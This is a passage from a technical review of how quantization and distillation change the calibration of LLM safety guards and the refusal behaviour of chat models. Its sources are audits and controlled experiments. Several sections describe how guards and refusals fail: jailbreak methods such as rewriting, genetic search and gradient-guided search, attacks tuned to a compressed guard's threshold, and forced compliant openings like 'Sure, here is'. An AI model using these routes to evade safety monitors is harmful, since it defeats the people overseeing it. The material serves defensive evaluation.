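*On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested nine guards on 12 datasets. Even the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) was 14.4% for prompts (WildGuard) and 11.4% for replies (MD-Judge). Several guards, including Llama Guard 3, gave most of their verdicts with 90% to 100% confidence but were wrong more often than that confidence implies.

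They also tried three repairs that need no retraining. Temperature scaling divides the logits by a number T, fitted on labelled data, and a T above 1 makes the guard less confident. Contextual calibration runs the guard on an input with no content, such as a single space, then divides each label's original probability by its probability on that empty input and rescales the results to add up to 1. Batch calibration is similar but estimates the guard's bias towards one label from a batch of unlabelled inputs instead of an empty one.

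The table shows ECE for prompts, first averaged over seven ordinary test sets and then on jailbreak prompts.

| Guard | Ordinary | Jailbreaks | Jailbreaks, temperature scaling | Jailbreaks, contextual calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 28.5% | 69.3% | 65.6% | 58.7% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 22.9% | 59.6% | 57.6% | 35.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 16.1% | 46.2% | 44.5% | 36.3% |
| Aegis Guard Defensive | 22.7% | 40.4% | 40.8% | 54.5% |
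| Aegis Guard Permissive | 22.0% | 54.4% | 51.9% | 52.5% |
| WildGuard | 14.4% | 34.9% | 34.3% | 26.2% |

Calibration was much worse on jailbreaks for every guard. WildGuard's ECE is odd, though, because Liu and colleagues also report an F1 of 92.8% on the same prompts. At that F1, at most 13.4% of its verdicts were wrong, and overconfidence can't add more to ECE than the error rate. Either WildGuard was often unsure about prompts it labelled correctly, or the ECE or F1 figure is wrong.

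Temperature scaling barely improved calibration on jailbreak prompts. It had a larger effect on replies, cutting Llama Guard 3's ECE under jailbreaks from 20.8% to 8.8% but raising MD-Judge's from 12.9% to 17.2%. Batch calibration, which is not in the table, raised ECE on jailbreak prompts for five of the six guards.

With two labels, contextual calibration has the same effect on verdicts as moving the threshold, although its results look better in the table. Llama Guard 3 gives a prompt containing only a space a 90.5% probability of being safe. Correcting for this bias makes the guard flag any prompt with an original score above 0.095, instead of 0.5. This helps on sets that contain only harmful prompts but hurts on sets where most prompts are harmless. On ToxicChat, which is 87% harmless, the guard's ECE rose from 14.5% to 21.7%. Aegis Guard Defensive gives the same prompt only a 29.4%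 probability of being safe, so the correction made it more lenient, and its ECE on jailbreaks rose by 14 points.

### Newer guards of different sizes

*Safety Reconstructed*, from September 2026, has more recent figures, averaged over seven test sets:

| Guard | Parameters | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | 2 billion | 19.8% | 0.183 |
| ShieldGemma | 9 billion | 11.9% | 0.119 |
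| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | 16.1% | 0.166 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 billion | 16.6% | 0.136 |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | 14.2% | 0.118 |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | 13.8% | 0.113 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 9.5% | 0.098 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 12.7% | 0.127 |
| LLaDA-Guard | 8 billion | 8.8% | 0.085 |

LLaDA-Guard, the paper's own model, compares how well the text fits each label instead of predicting the label directly. The smallest guard in each family is the worst calibrated, but ShieldGemma's largest version is less well calibrated than its middle one. These figures compare guards of different sizes, not an original with its compressed copy, so they can't show what quantizing or distilling a particular guard would do.

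The averages also hide large differences between test sets. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard has an ECE of 3.2% on one set of replies and 26.9% on OpenAI's moderation prompts. The test used Qwen3Guard's strict mode, so some of the model's apparent overconfidence may be disagreement about what counts as harmful.

Llama Guard 4 does especially badly on a third metric, the average of −log(probability given to the correct label), which penalizes confident mistakes most. It scores 1.69, against 0.47 for Llama Guard 3. If a guard gives a harmful prompt only a 0.001 probability of being harmful, that prompt adds 6.9 to the sum being averaged, and a small threshold change won't make the guard flag it.

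Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026) report much lower calibration errors in *ProbGuard*, but for a different quantity, the chance that a chat model's finished reply will be unsafe. Their guard predicts this chance from the probabilities the chat model assigns to its next tokens as it begins the reply. For training and testing, they estimated the chance by having the chat model complete each opening 16 times and taking the share of completions that a separate classifier labeled unsafe.

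The Brier scores also compare models of different sizes. After five tokens of the reply, the score was 0.017 with 8 billion parameters, 0.020 with 4 billion and 0.024 with 0.6 billion. After 20 tokens, the scores were 0.016, 0.017 and 0.023. The smallest version is somewhat worse and improves proportionally less with extra text. The strongest existing guard in one comparison scored 0.115 after ten tokens, but its developers hadn't trained it to predict this quantity.

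### Calibration before and after quantization

The direct measurements of confidence before and after quantization come from general language models answering multiple-choice or yes/no questions, not from guards. *When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (Proskurina, Brun and colleagues, 2024) used GPTQ to quantize several models to 4 bits, and calibration error tended to rise. Confidence changed most on questions where the original model had been unsure, which for a guard would be the prompts near the decision threshold.

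*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found mostly minor changes in calibration, in both directions, at 4 and 8 bits. One of its tests, detecting toxic comments, is close to a guard's task, although it used prompted general models instead of trained classifiers. On that test, 4-bit quantization lowered Llama-2-7B's accuracy by 14% and its average confidence by 13%. When accuracy and confidence fall together, calibration error can stay about the same even though the classifier gets much worse.

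In other models, confidence doesn't fall with accuracy. Khan, Logesh L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, simulated simple rounding on two small Qwen3 models and asked each 1,200 multiple-choice questions:

| Model | Bits | Accuracy | Average confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 16 | 49.4% | 67.6% | 18.2% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 48.7% | 67.0% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4 | 35.1% | 68.3% | 33.2% |
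| Qwen3-1.7B | 16 | 67.4% | 91.4% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 8 | 67.0% | 91.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 4 | 61.8% | 90.2% | 28.4% |

At 8 bits, almost nothing changed. At 4 bits, the smaller model lost 14 points of accuracy and became slightly more confident. It also favoured one answer position (A, B, C or D) much more strongly, regardless of the answer's content. A similar bias in a guard could push many scores towards "safe" or "unsafe". When Khan and colleagues replaced the rounding errors with random noise of the same size, one draw left the position bias at its original level and another more than doubled it. The bias may therefore be hard to predict from the bit width alone. More careful methods such as GPTQ usually lose less accuracy at 4 bits than this simple rounding.

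*Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models* (Yang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has the broadest comparison, covering eight models and nine datasets. With four standard methods of rounding to 4 bits, ECE got worse in 58% to 67% of the combinations and the Brier score in 78% to 86%, so checking only ECE could miss some of the damage.

One of the tests resembles a guard's decision because the model must answer yes or no, in this case to whether a passage contains the answer to a question. After GPTQ rounding tuned on Wikipedia text, the quantized models agreed with the originals on only 74% of these decisions, averaged over the eight models. Agreement rose to 85% when three quarters of the tuning samples were examples on which the original was unsure. It was 81% when all of them were, so including some ordinary text helped.

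A developer could try the same with a guard by tuning the rounding on prompts that score near its threshold. Red Hat used general-purpose samples for its 4-bit Llama Guard 4. The benefit may not extend to everything the guard does, since the best mix for the yes/no decisions did worse than milder mixes on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

### Soft and hard teacher labels

Distillation affects confidence through the student's training targets, which can be the teacher's probabilities (soft labels) or only its verdicts (hard labels). Suppose the teacher assigns a 0.7 probability of harm to each prompt in a group of similar prompts, and 70% of them are harmful. A student that matches the soft labels perfectly also outputs 0.7, which is well calibrated. The hard label for every prompt in the group is "unsafe", so a student that matches the hard labels perfectly outputs 1.0, which is overconfident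 because 30% of the prompts are harmless.

Soft labels are only as good as the teacher's calibration. If the teacher answers 0.97 for prompts that are harmful 80% of the time, a faithful student does too. Adding the dataset's own labels can correct this in principle. For one prompt, the loss from the first section is lowest when

q = (1 − λ) · p + λ · c

where q is the student's probability, p the teacher's, c the dataset label and λ the weight on that label. With equal weights, the overconfident teacher above and a student that can't tell the prompts apart, the best q is 0.5 × 0.97 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.885. That is closer to the true rate of 80%. But a student that memorizes individual training prompts moves towards 0 or 1 on each of them, and may become overconfident on new ones.

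Lee and colleagues got their best HarmAug F1 and AUPRC scores with hard labels, but neither metric measures calibration. Hard labels are likely to produce more scores near 0 and 1, so a developer who chooses them for better detection should check whether moving the threshold still gives useful control over false alarms.

### Resetting the threshold after compression

The developer needs to set the threshold using scores from the compressed model itself. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) gives the same advice for language models that decline to answer when unsure, because quantization can invalidate a calibration done at full precision.

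One practical way to set the threshold is to fix the false positive rate. To allow 5% false alarms, the developer runs the build on 1,000 harmless messages typical of real traffic and sets the threshold so that it flags the 50 with the highest scores. The developer then measures recall and the false positive rate at that threshold on a second set of labelled messages, both harmful and harmless. With 1,000 harmless messages, the margin of error on the 5% is about 1.4 percentage points either way. A target of 0.1% needs a much larger sample, because a single message out of 1,000 would determine the threshold.

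Temperature scaling can't replace this step for a guard with a threshold of 0.5. If rounding has moved a logit from 0.20 to −0.10, dividing it by any positive temperature leaves it negative, so the prompt still passes. Yang and colleagues confirmed that temperature scaling changed no decisions in their quantized models. More flexible corrections raised accuracy from 68% to about 70%, but lowered agreement with the original models from 82% to as little as 77%. A developer therefore has to choose between reproducing the original model's verdicts and getting more verdicts right.

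Moving the threshold fully corrects a shift in the logits only if they all shift by the same amount. Suppose rounding lowers a harmful prompt's logit from 0.2 to −0.1 and raises a harmless one's from −0.2 to 0.1. The harmless prompt now scores higher, so any threshold that catches the harmful one also flags the harmless one. *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models* (2026) cites earlier evidence that recalibration works on quantized models, which suggests at least part of the distortion is systematic.

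A threshold that works on ordinary data may fail under attack. In the uniform example, if the threshold is lowered from 0.5 to 0.426, an attacker only has to push the logit down by another 0.3. If attacks fitted to the compressed guard reach a logit of −3, a score of about 0.047, the threshold would have to be below 0.047 to stop them, which might cause an unacceptable number of false alarms.

Huang and colleagues found that a single threshold can work much better against some jailbreak methods than others. They set each guard's threshold on a validation set and tested it against six methods, each with 100 harmful requests from the AdvBench dataset. With a version of Qwen3Guard that checks replies as the chat model writes them, 4% of attempts succeeded for one method and 40% for another. Without a guard, the rates were 58% and 55%, respectively.

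Adding known attacks to the validation data would help against similar attacks, but a new attack could still produce lower scores. A stricter test is to tailor attacks to the compressed guard with its new threshold in place, then lower the threshold enough to stop those attacks and measure how many harmless messages the guard would block.

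## Audits of refusal in quantized chat models

Researchers have tested refusal in quantized chat models far more often than the verdicts of quantized guards. The results are relevant to guards because developers fine-tune many guards from the same language models and quantize them with the same software.

The comparison between chat models and guards is weak, though, because a guard mostly chooses between two words. A chat model writes a free-form reply, which may refuse and then comply anyway, so someone has to decide whether it counts as a refusal.

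### Quality scores as a proxy for safety

Developers often check a quantized model's general quality first and cut back on safety tests if the quality looks fine. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tests this shortcut on six open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters.

The study has 51 rows, each for one model in one format. Forty use GGUF formats, five use AWQ and six use GPTQ. (Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 125 v3*, from the same project, explains that the Phi-2 model's architecture is incompatible with AWQ.) The number in a GGUF name such as Q5_K_M is roughly the number of bits per weight. Kadadekar compared each build with the full-precision model, or with an 8-bit build for the two largest models.

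A row is a "hidden danger" if quality falls by no more than 2 points while the refusal rate falls by at least 10, and a "near-hidden danger" if quality falls by up to 5 points. The table lists all ten such rows. BERTScore measures quality by rating how similar a reply is to a reference text.

| Model | Format | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusal (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
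| Llama 3.2-1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| Llama 3.2-3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral-7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | Q3_K_S | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral-7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Q2_K | +2.4 | −12.3 |
| Mistral-7B (near-hidden) | Q2_K | −2.1 | −11.4 |

Seven of the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds are hidden dangers, out of nine hidden dangers in total. The table omits the AWQ and GPTQ builds of Qwen2.5-1.5B because they lost quality as well as safety, and an ordinary quality check would catch the quality loss.

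GGUF builds with 5 or more bits changed very little:

| Format | Builds | Hidden dangers | Largest change in refusal, by AI judge (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 4 | 0 | 2.6 |
| Q6_K | 6 | 0 | 1.8 |
| Q5_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q4_K_M | 6 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Q3_K_S | 6 | 1 | 8.2 |
| Q2_K | 6 | 1, plus 1 near-hidden | 16.4 |
| AWQ | 5 | 3 | 56.8 |
| GPTQ | 6 | 4 | 51.4 |

Q4_K_M looks as good as Q5_K_M here, but Kadadekar rejected one of the six Q4_K_M builds after further safety checks. Chimeraforge's *Technical Report 142* treats Q5_K_M as a conservative minimum that still needs a review for each model.

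The first table appears to count refusals by searching for typical refusal phrases, while the second uses a language model, Gemma 3 12B, as a judge. The Q3_K_S build of Llama 3.2-1B lost 13.6 points by the first method, but no Q3_K_S build changed by more than 8.2 points by the second, so at least that row would miss the 10-point cutoff if the judge were used. For one build of Mistral-7B, the two methods differ by 65 points.

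The losses are unlikely to be due to chance. They are all multiples of 1/220, which suggests a set of 220 prompts, so even a loss of 12.3 points would be a net change of 27 prompts. Kadadekar also had a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabel 11,470 replies and answers. Its labels matched the first judge's on 89.9% of them, and none of the ten rows changed category.

A more serious concern is that Kadadekar ran the GGUF builds, including the baselines, in llama.cpp, but ran the AWQ and GPTQ builds in other programs. If those programs formatted the conversation differently, a model might refuse less often even without any damage from rounding. The paper doesn't report the original models' refusal rates in the other programs, which would separate the two causes. It is also odd that rounding a model to 4 bits would raise its quality score by 8 points, and *Technical Report 125 v3* describes such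 gains as distortion. The AWQ and GPTQ losses may therefore be real for those installations but not typical of the rounding methods.

Kadadekar also computed 36 correlations between a quality metric and a safety metric within each of the six models. All 36 were positive for some models and negative for others. This is weak evidence against using quality as a proxy for safety, since six signs chosen at random would include both positives and negatives 97% of the time. The hidden-danger rows are better evidence, because each is a specific build that a quality check would have approved.

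### Internal probes and the refusal-template screen

Kadadekar then probed 17 models (the six originals and the eleven AWQ and GPTQ builds) for internal signs that could identify the dangerous builds.

Changes in first-token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about how to begin its reply, did not distinguish dangerous builds from the others. Neither did changes in calibration. The refusal direction is a pattern in the activations that helps determine whether a model refuses. Its cosine similarity to the original was above 0.97 in every quantized model, where 1 would mean an identical direction, so a build could lose most of its refusals while keeping this direction almost intact.

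The fourth probe found the neurons that responded most differently to harmful and harmless prompts. Rounding caused 1.39 times as much error in these neurons as in others, but this was equally true of dangerous and harmless builds. With only eleven quantized models, the probes could have missed a moderate difference between the two groups, so these results don't rule out an internal sign that a build is dangerous.

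A screen based on the wording of refusals, the Refusal Template Stability Index (RTSI), did better. Aligned models tend to refuse with a few stock openings, but the dangerous builds tended to lose that consistency. RTSI combines four features of a model's refusals: the share that use the most common opening, the rate of distinct openings, the entropy of the openings, and the average length.

RTSI = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + w₃φ₃ + w₄φ₄

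Each φ is the size of the change in one feature after quantization, rescaled so that the smallest change in the study is 0 and the largest is 1. Each weight w is proportional to how strongly that feature correlates with lost refusals. In the GPTQ build of Llama 3.2-1B, which had an RTSI of 0.43, the most common opening's share fell by 33.5 points, the rate of distinct openings rose by 40.5 points, and the average refusal became 68 tokens longer.

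Kadadekar treats a score below 0.10 as low risk. Of the 45 non-baseline builds, 23 scored below 0.10, and none of them was a hidden or near-hidden danger. The result was the same when Kadadekar left out each build in turn and recalculated the weights and ranges from the other 44.

The screen's weights, ranges and cutoffs all come from this one set of builds, so it needs recalibration for use in other settings. For example, if another developer's most extreme build changes only half as much, rescaling on that developer's data would double every φ, and a build could cross the 0.10 cutoff without behaving any differently. Kadadekar recommends recalibrating for models above 13 billion parameters, for a different family of judge, and for prompts in other languages or with several turns. Leaving out one build at a time doesn't test whether these four features and this cutoff were good choices.

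A much simpler rule would have done about as well on the same data. Flagging every AWQ, GPTQ, Q3_K_S and Q2_K build catches all ten dangerous rows and leaves 22 builds unflagged, without running any prompts. Like the screen, this rule benefits from hindsight, but it shows how much of the screen's success could come from recognizing the format. The screen also has no direct equivalent for a guard, which writes "unsafe" the same way every time.

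### Uneven losses in Qwen3

*Jagged Robustness* found that two 4-bit versions of the same chat model moved in opposite directions. Agnihotri and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B at 16 bits, with 8-bit integers (INT8), with plain 4-bit integers (INT4), and with AWQ, which also uses 4 bits. They gave each version 300 prompts from each test set and used DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the judge.

| Version | Unsafe requests fulfilled | Deceptive behaviour | Detailed instructions followed | Ordinary chat requests fulfilled |
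|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14.7% | 42.7% | 83.3% | 66.0% |
| INT8 | 13.3% | 47.0% | 80.3% | 62.7% |
| AWQ | 11.0% | 45.3% | 77.7% | 62.3% |
| INT4 | 19.0% | 53.7% | 82.3% | 57.7% |

The INT4 build complied with more unsafe requests than the original model, and the AWQ build complied with fewer. AWQ may not have made the model any better at recognizing harm, because that build also followed harmless instructions less often. The INT4 result is more worrying because that build was also less successful with ordinary requests.

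These are small differences without confidence intervals. An increase from 14.7% to 19.0% is 13 more requests out of 300. Zhuang, Li and Fan, in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for the smallest change that a test on the same prompts can reliably detect. For the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detection, it is about

2.8 × √(churn / number of prompts)

Agnihotri and colleagues don't report churn, the share of labels that change after quantization. Kaya's *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) found that 4-bit rounding changed 8% to 18.5% of labels, depending on the model. At those rates, the smallest detectable change with 300 prompts is 4.6 to 7.0 points. The 4.3-point increase in unsafe compliance is below that range, while the 11-point increase in deception is well above it.

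The smaller Qwen3-1.7B appeared to lose far more of its safety at INT4, mostly because the model broke down and the judge counted some of the incoherent text as compliance. Measured compliance on 450 unsafe requests rose from 56.7% to 77.6%, but 42% of the INT4 replies were incoherent, by a check for repeated three-word sequences, compared with 3.1% of the original's. Even if every coherent INT4 reply complied, only 58% of all replies would be both coherent and compliant. That share was at least 53.6% for the original, so it rose by at most 4.4 points and may have fallen.

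### Audits with small or opposite effects

The first audits gave mixed results. *Decoding Compressed Trust* (Hong and colleagues, 2024) was a broad study of compressed chat models. According to *Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026), it found that compression can make a model refuse less or more, and that moderate 4-bit quantization sometimes preserved or even improved trustworthiness compared with coarser compression. *Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (2024) reported that W8A8 builds kept their safety while W4A16 builds tended to lose some, including a drop of 10.5% for Llama 3.

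Belkhiter, Zizzo and Maffeis (2024), in *HarmLevelBench*, ran several attacks on the chat model Vicuna 13B and its AWQ-quantized version. They attacked the quantized version directly and also reused prompts produced against the original. The table shows human-judged success rates on 56 harmful questions.

| Attack | Original | AWQ, attacked directly | AWQ, prompts reused from the original |
|---|---|---|---|
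| No attack, plain question | 33.9% | 44.6% | |
| A second model rewrites the request | 94.6% | 85.7% | 66.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 100% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Gradient-guided search | 92.9% | 66.1% | 42.9% |

The AWQ build answered only six more of the plain questions. It looks much more robust when the attacker reuses old prompts, but most of that advantage disappears for the rewriting attack and the genetic algorithm when the attacker targets the build itself. For those two attacks, testing only with old prompts would overstate the build's robustness, the same error that the invented numbers in the first section illustrate. The gradient-guided search still did worse against the AWQ build, either because the build resists it better or because rounding made the search less effective.

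In a later and much larger audit, *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability*, Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2025) tested 66 quantized variants of four models and had people label 4,268 answers. No method was consistently the safest across models, bit widths and benchmarks. Quantization-aware training could also reduce safety, and some of its variants did worse than post-training methods. This matters for guards because Meta used quantization-aware training for most of Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4.

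Prasad and Pal (2026), in *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, found that standard quantization was usually harmless. They tested nine models at 16 bits, 8 bits (GPTQ) and 4 bits (AWQ), collected about 322,000 replies, and had six models judge them. At 4 bits, attack success stayed the same or fell for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which already had the weakest safety before quantization. Its attack success rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

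Kaya cites a study by Wu and colleagues in which quantization shrank the decision margins of sixteen models instead of adding random noise, and affected some kinds of decision more than others. A decision margin is the gap between the scores of two possible answers. Choosing between two answers is closer to a guard's task than writing a free reply, because a guard compares the scores of "safe" and "unsafe".

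In *QuantiBias* (2026), the quantized models also still refused harmful requests and did not refuse more harmless ones, but they gave more stereotyped answers to open questions, in all eight languages tested. The author, Emilio Ferrara, lists models with up to 31 billion parameters in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026), which makes this a useful check on audits limited to small models. A test of refusals alone would miss the change in bias, and an average over several kinds of safety could miss it too.

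### Why the audits disagree

The studies disagree partly because they tested different models. The largest losses are in models that were small or already weak, such as Llama 3.2-1B and SmolLM3-3B. Size can't fully explain the results, because Kadadekar also found losses in Mistral-7B, and Agnihotri and colleagues found that compliance fell in the AWQ version of a 4-billion-parameter model.

The rounding method affects compliance even when the model and nominal bit width stay the same. Kaya tested several 4-bit builds of two models. In one test, Kaya supplied the compliant opening of a reply and the model continued it. In the other, the model received jailbreak prompts and wrote the whole reply. The table shows the change in compliance from the original model, in points.

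| 4-bit build | Qwen2.5-3B, opening supplied | Llama 3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Default method of the mlx-lm software | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | (build failed) | −5.2 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The AWQ change for Llama and both Q4_K_M changes are small enough to be noise. An auditor who tested only the default build of Llama would conclude that 4-bit rounding makes it more cautious, but one who tested AWQ or Q4_K_M would find no clear effect. Random weight changes of the same size had no consistent effect, so the number of bits alone can't predict the result.

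Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2-3B, with very different results. Refusal fell 22.7 points in Kadadekar's AWQ build, but Kaya's showed no clear change. It fell 20.9 points in Kadadekar's GPTQ build, while Kaya's became more cautious. The two researchers used different prompts, quantization software and ways of counting refusals. Kaya also sent identical tokens to the two programs that ran the models, and found no significant difference between them at full precision. Without a similar check, a developer can't tell whether a large loss comes from the rounding or from the rest of the setup. Both audits found little change in refusal with Q4_K_M, and 8-bit builds did well in most of the audits.

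The choice of judge can change the results as much as quantization does. Agnihotri and colleagues measured the original Qwen3-4B's compliance with unsafe requests at 14.7% in one experiment and 35.9% in another, which used the same benchmark but a different judge and setup. The INT4 build complied more often in both, by 4.3 and 8.2 points. Kaya labelled 800 replies by hand and compared the labels with an AI judge's. For Qwen2.5-3B, the increase in harmful replies was 6.2 points by the judge's labels and 19.4 by Kaya's, the latter with a wide margin of error. Much of the disagreement was over replies that had started to comply when they reached the length limit.

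Incoherent text can raise or lower a model's score. The judge seems to have counted some of Qwen3-1.7B's gibberish as compliance. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) includes a test that measures the share of replies a classifier labels harmful, so a broken model could score well if the classifier rated its gibberish harmless. An audit should therefore report incoherent replies separately.

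Chat models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same model can refuse a request once and comply the next time. At a higher temperature, they choose unlikely tokens more often. In Larsen's *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 18% to 28% of harmful prompts got both responses across 20 combinations of random seed and temperature, with no change to the weights. Prasad and Pal found that higher temperature made vulnerable models' decisions much less stable, even when the average attack success rate changed only modestly. Quantization and higher temperature usually did not amplify each other's effects.

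The number of replies per prompt also affects the failure rate. One test in *Q-resafe* (2025) samples 49 replies to each request under different settings, whereas Kaya generated one. If a model complies on 2% of independent attempts, it has a 63% chance of complying at least once in 49 attempts. Two audits of the same model could therefore report failure rates of 2% and 63% if one generates a single reply per request and the other counts a request as a failure when any of 49 replies is harmful.

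Quantization can change the labels on individual prompts even when the model always chooses the most likely token. In Kaya's 8-bit builds, the label changed on 3% to 10% of prompts, although the overall rates of harmful replies did not change significantly. Finding a few prompts that only the quantized model answers is therefore weak evidence that it refuses less overall.

Audits can also miss settings outside the model file. A language model stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a key-value cache, which serving software can quantize separately from the weights. In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou measured the effect on eleven models with up to 72 billion parameters. They found no bit width that was safe for every model. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of its text prediction got only 3% worse.

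Judges and sampling are much less of a problem in guard tests, because a tester can compare the guard's verdict with a dataset label and read the probability of "unsafe" directly instead of sampling a reply. The model, the rounding method and the serving software, including its cache precision, still matter because the guard processes the whole conversation before giving its one-word verdict.

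## Controlled experiments on why rounding changes refusal

An audit compares a quantized model with its original, so it can't show whether refusal changed because of the rounding itself or would have changed after any equally large change to the weights. In a November 2026 study, Kaya separated these possibilities by altering models' weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in patterns no quantizer would produce. If any change that large affects refusal, bit width would be a reasonable guide to risk. But two 4-bit builds of the same model can behave differently if the pattern of the errors matters, and each would then need its own test.

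### Kaya's design

Kaya tested three chat models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama 3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main 4-bit builds use mlx-lm's default method, which rounds each weight to the nearest available value, with a shared scale for every 64 weights. An 8-bit build of each model shows how much the results change when the rounding is very fine.

Kaya ran two main tests. In the "forced start", the model receives one of 562 harmful requests together with the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, and continues from there. Kaya took those tokens from a copy of the same model with its refusals removed. In the "free start", the model receives a jailbreak prompt and writes the whole reply. Kaya first explored this setting on 200 prompts, then ran the test on 400 others.

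Every comparison is paired, with both builds receiving the same prompts. Kaya wrote down the main tests and decision rules before collecting the data for them, but in a private repository rather than a public registry.

A language model judged the replies. For the forced start, Kaya also labelled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build produced each reply. These included every pair whose two replies the judge labelled differently, plus a random sample of the rest, weighted to represent all 562 prompts.

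### Churn without a net shift

Many labels can change without any overall change in refusal. When Kaya generated 100 replies twice from the same weights, the text was identical. The 8-bit builds predicted reference text almost as well as the original models, yet only 7% to 35% of their forced-start replies matched the original models' replies token for token. These builds changed 3% to 10% of labels, but the rate of harmful replies changed by at most 1.2 points, which is within the noise.

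Kaya's explanation is that these models always choose the most likely token. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny change in the weights can swap them, and the rest of the reply then follows from a different start. The label can change in either direction. If a prompts go from harmful to harmless and b go the other way, out of n prompts,

churn = (a + b) / n

shift = (b − a) / n

For 4-bit Llama in the forced start, 52 labels changed to harmless and 52 to harmful, so churn was 18.5% and the net shift was zero. For 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B, 33 changed to harmless and 68 to harmful, so churn was similar at 18.0%, but the net shift was 6.2 points toward harmful. Churn of this size also occurs without quantization. With random sampling, two runs of the unmodified Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, compared with 19.4% for a run of the original and a run of the 4-bit build.

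A guard's verdict can't drift in this way because no generated text comes before it. But churn can occur without generated text. *The Vulnerability Window* (Shewale, Kumar and Yadav, 2026) studied reward models, which score replies so that a program can pick the better one. In one 4-bit build with a billion parameters, 60 correct choices became wrong and 59 wrong ones became right, out of 2,985. Accuracy fell by only 0.03 points, although 4% of the decisions had changed.

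### Two shifts in opposite directions

With a forced start, 4-bit Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content more often than the original. The rate rose from 18.0% to 24.2% by the judge's labels, and by 19.4 points (95% interval 6.0 to 33.4) by the human labels. Among the pairs where the judge gave the two replies different labels, Kaya found harm only in the 4-bit reply 34 times and only in the original's reply 9 times. The increase is therefore well supported, but its size is uncertain. The other two models showed no significant shift in this test.

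In the free start, 4-bit Llama complied with 34.8% of the jailbreak prompts, against 45.0% for the original. Its 8-bit build showed no clear change. The lower figure looks like an improvement in safety, but the 4-bit build also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, 15.2% instead of 9.5%. On plainly worded safe requests, its refusal rate hardly moved. The build seems to react more strongly to the style of a jailbreak without getting better at recognizing harm. (The comparison on harmless requests was exploratory, and it rests on 17 new refusals against 5 lost ones.)

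When Kaya started Llama's replies to the same jailbreak prompts with "Sure, here is", the shift disappeared, so it seems to depend on the opening Llama generates itself. Qwen2.5-3B, by contrast, showed a clear shift only after a strongly compliant opening.

On the first 200 jailbreak prompts, 4-bit Qwen3-4B complied 10.0 percentage points more often than the original model. On the 400 held-out prompts, the difference was 3.8 points and no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

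### Matched changes to the weights

Kaya computed the rounding error E for each weight matrix W by subtracting the original weights from the rounded ones, then built models with altered versions of E. The table applies each change to the four example weights from the first section. The shuffled order and the Gaussian noise in the table are made up.

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
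| Original weights, W | 0.75 | −0.31 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Real rounding, W + E | 0.70 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| Shuffled error | 0.76 | −0.35 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Gaussian error | 0.78 | −0.37 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Reversed error, W − E | 0.80 | −0.32 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Half the error, W + ½E | 0.725 | −0.305 | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| Twice the error, W + 2E | 0.65 | −0.29 | 0.08 | −0.04 |

The next table shows how far each build moved from the original, in points, by the judge's labels.

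| Build | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama 3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Real error, run at 16 bits | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian error, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

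**Real error at 16 bits.** This build has the rounded values but runs as an ordinary 16-bit model. It reproduces both shifts, which rules out the low-bit arithmetic as the cause.

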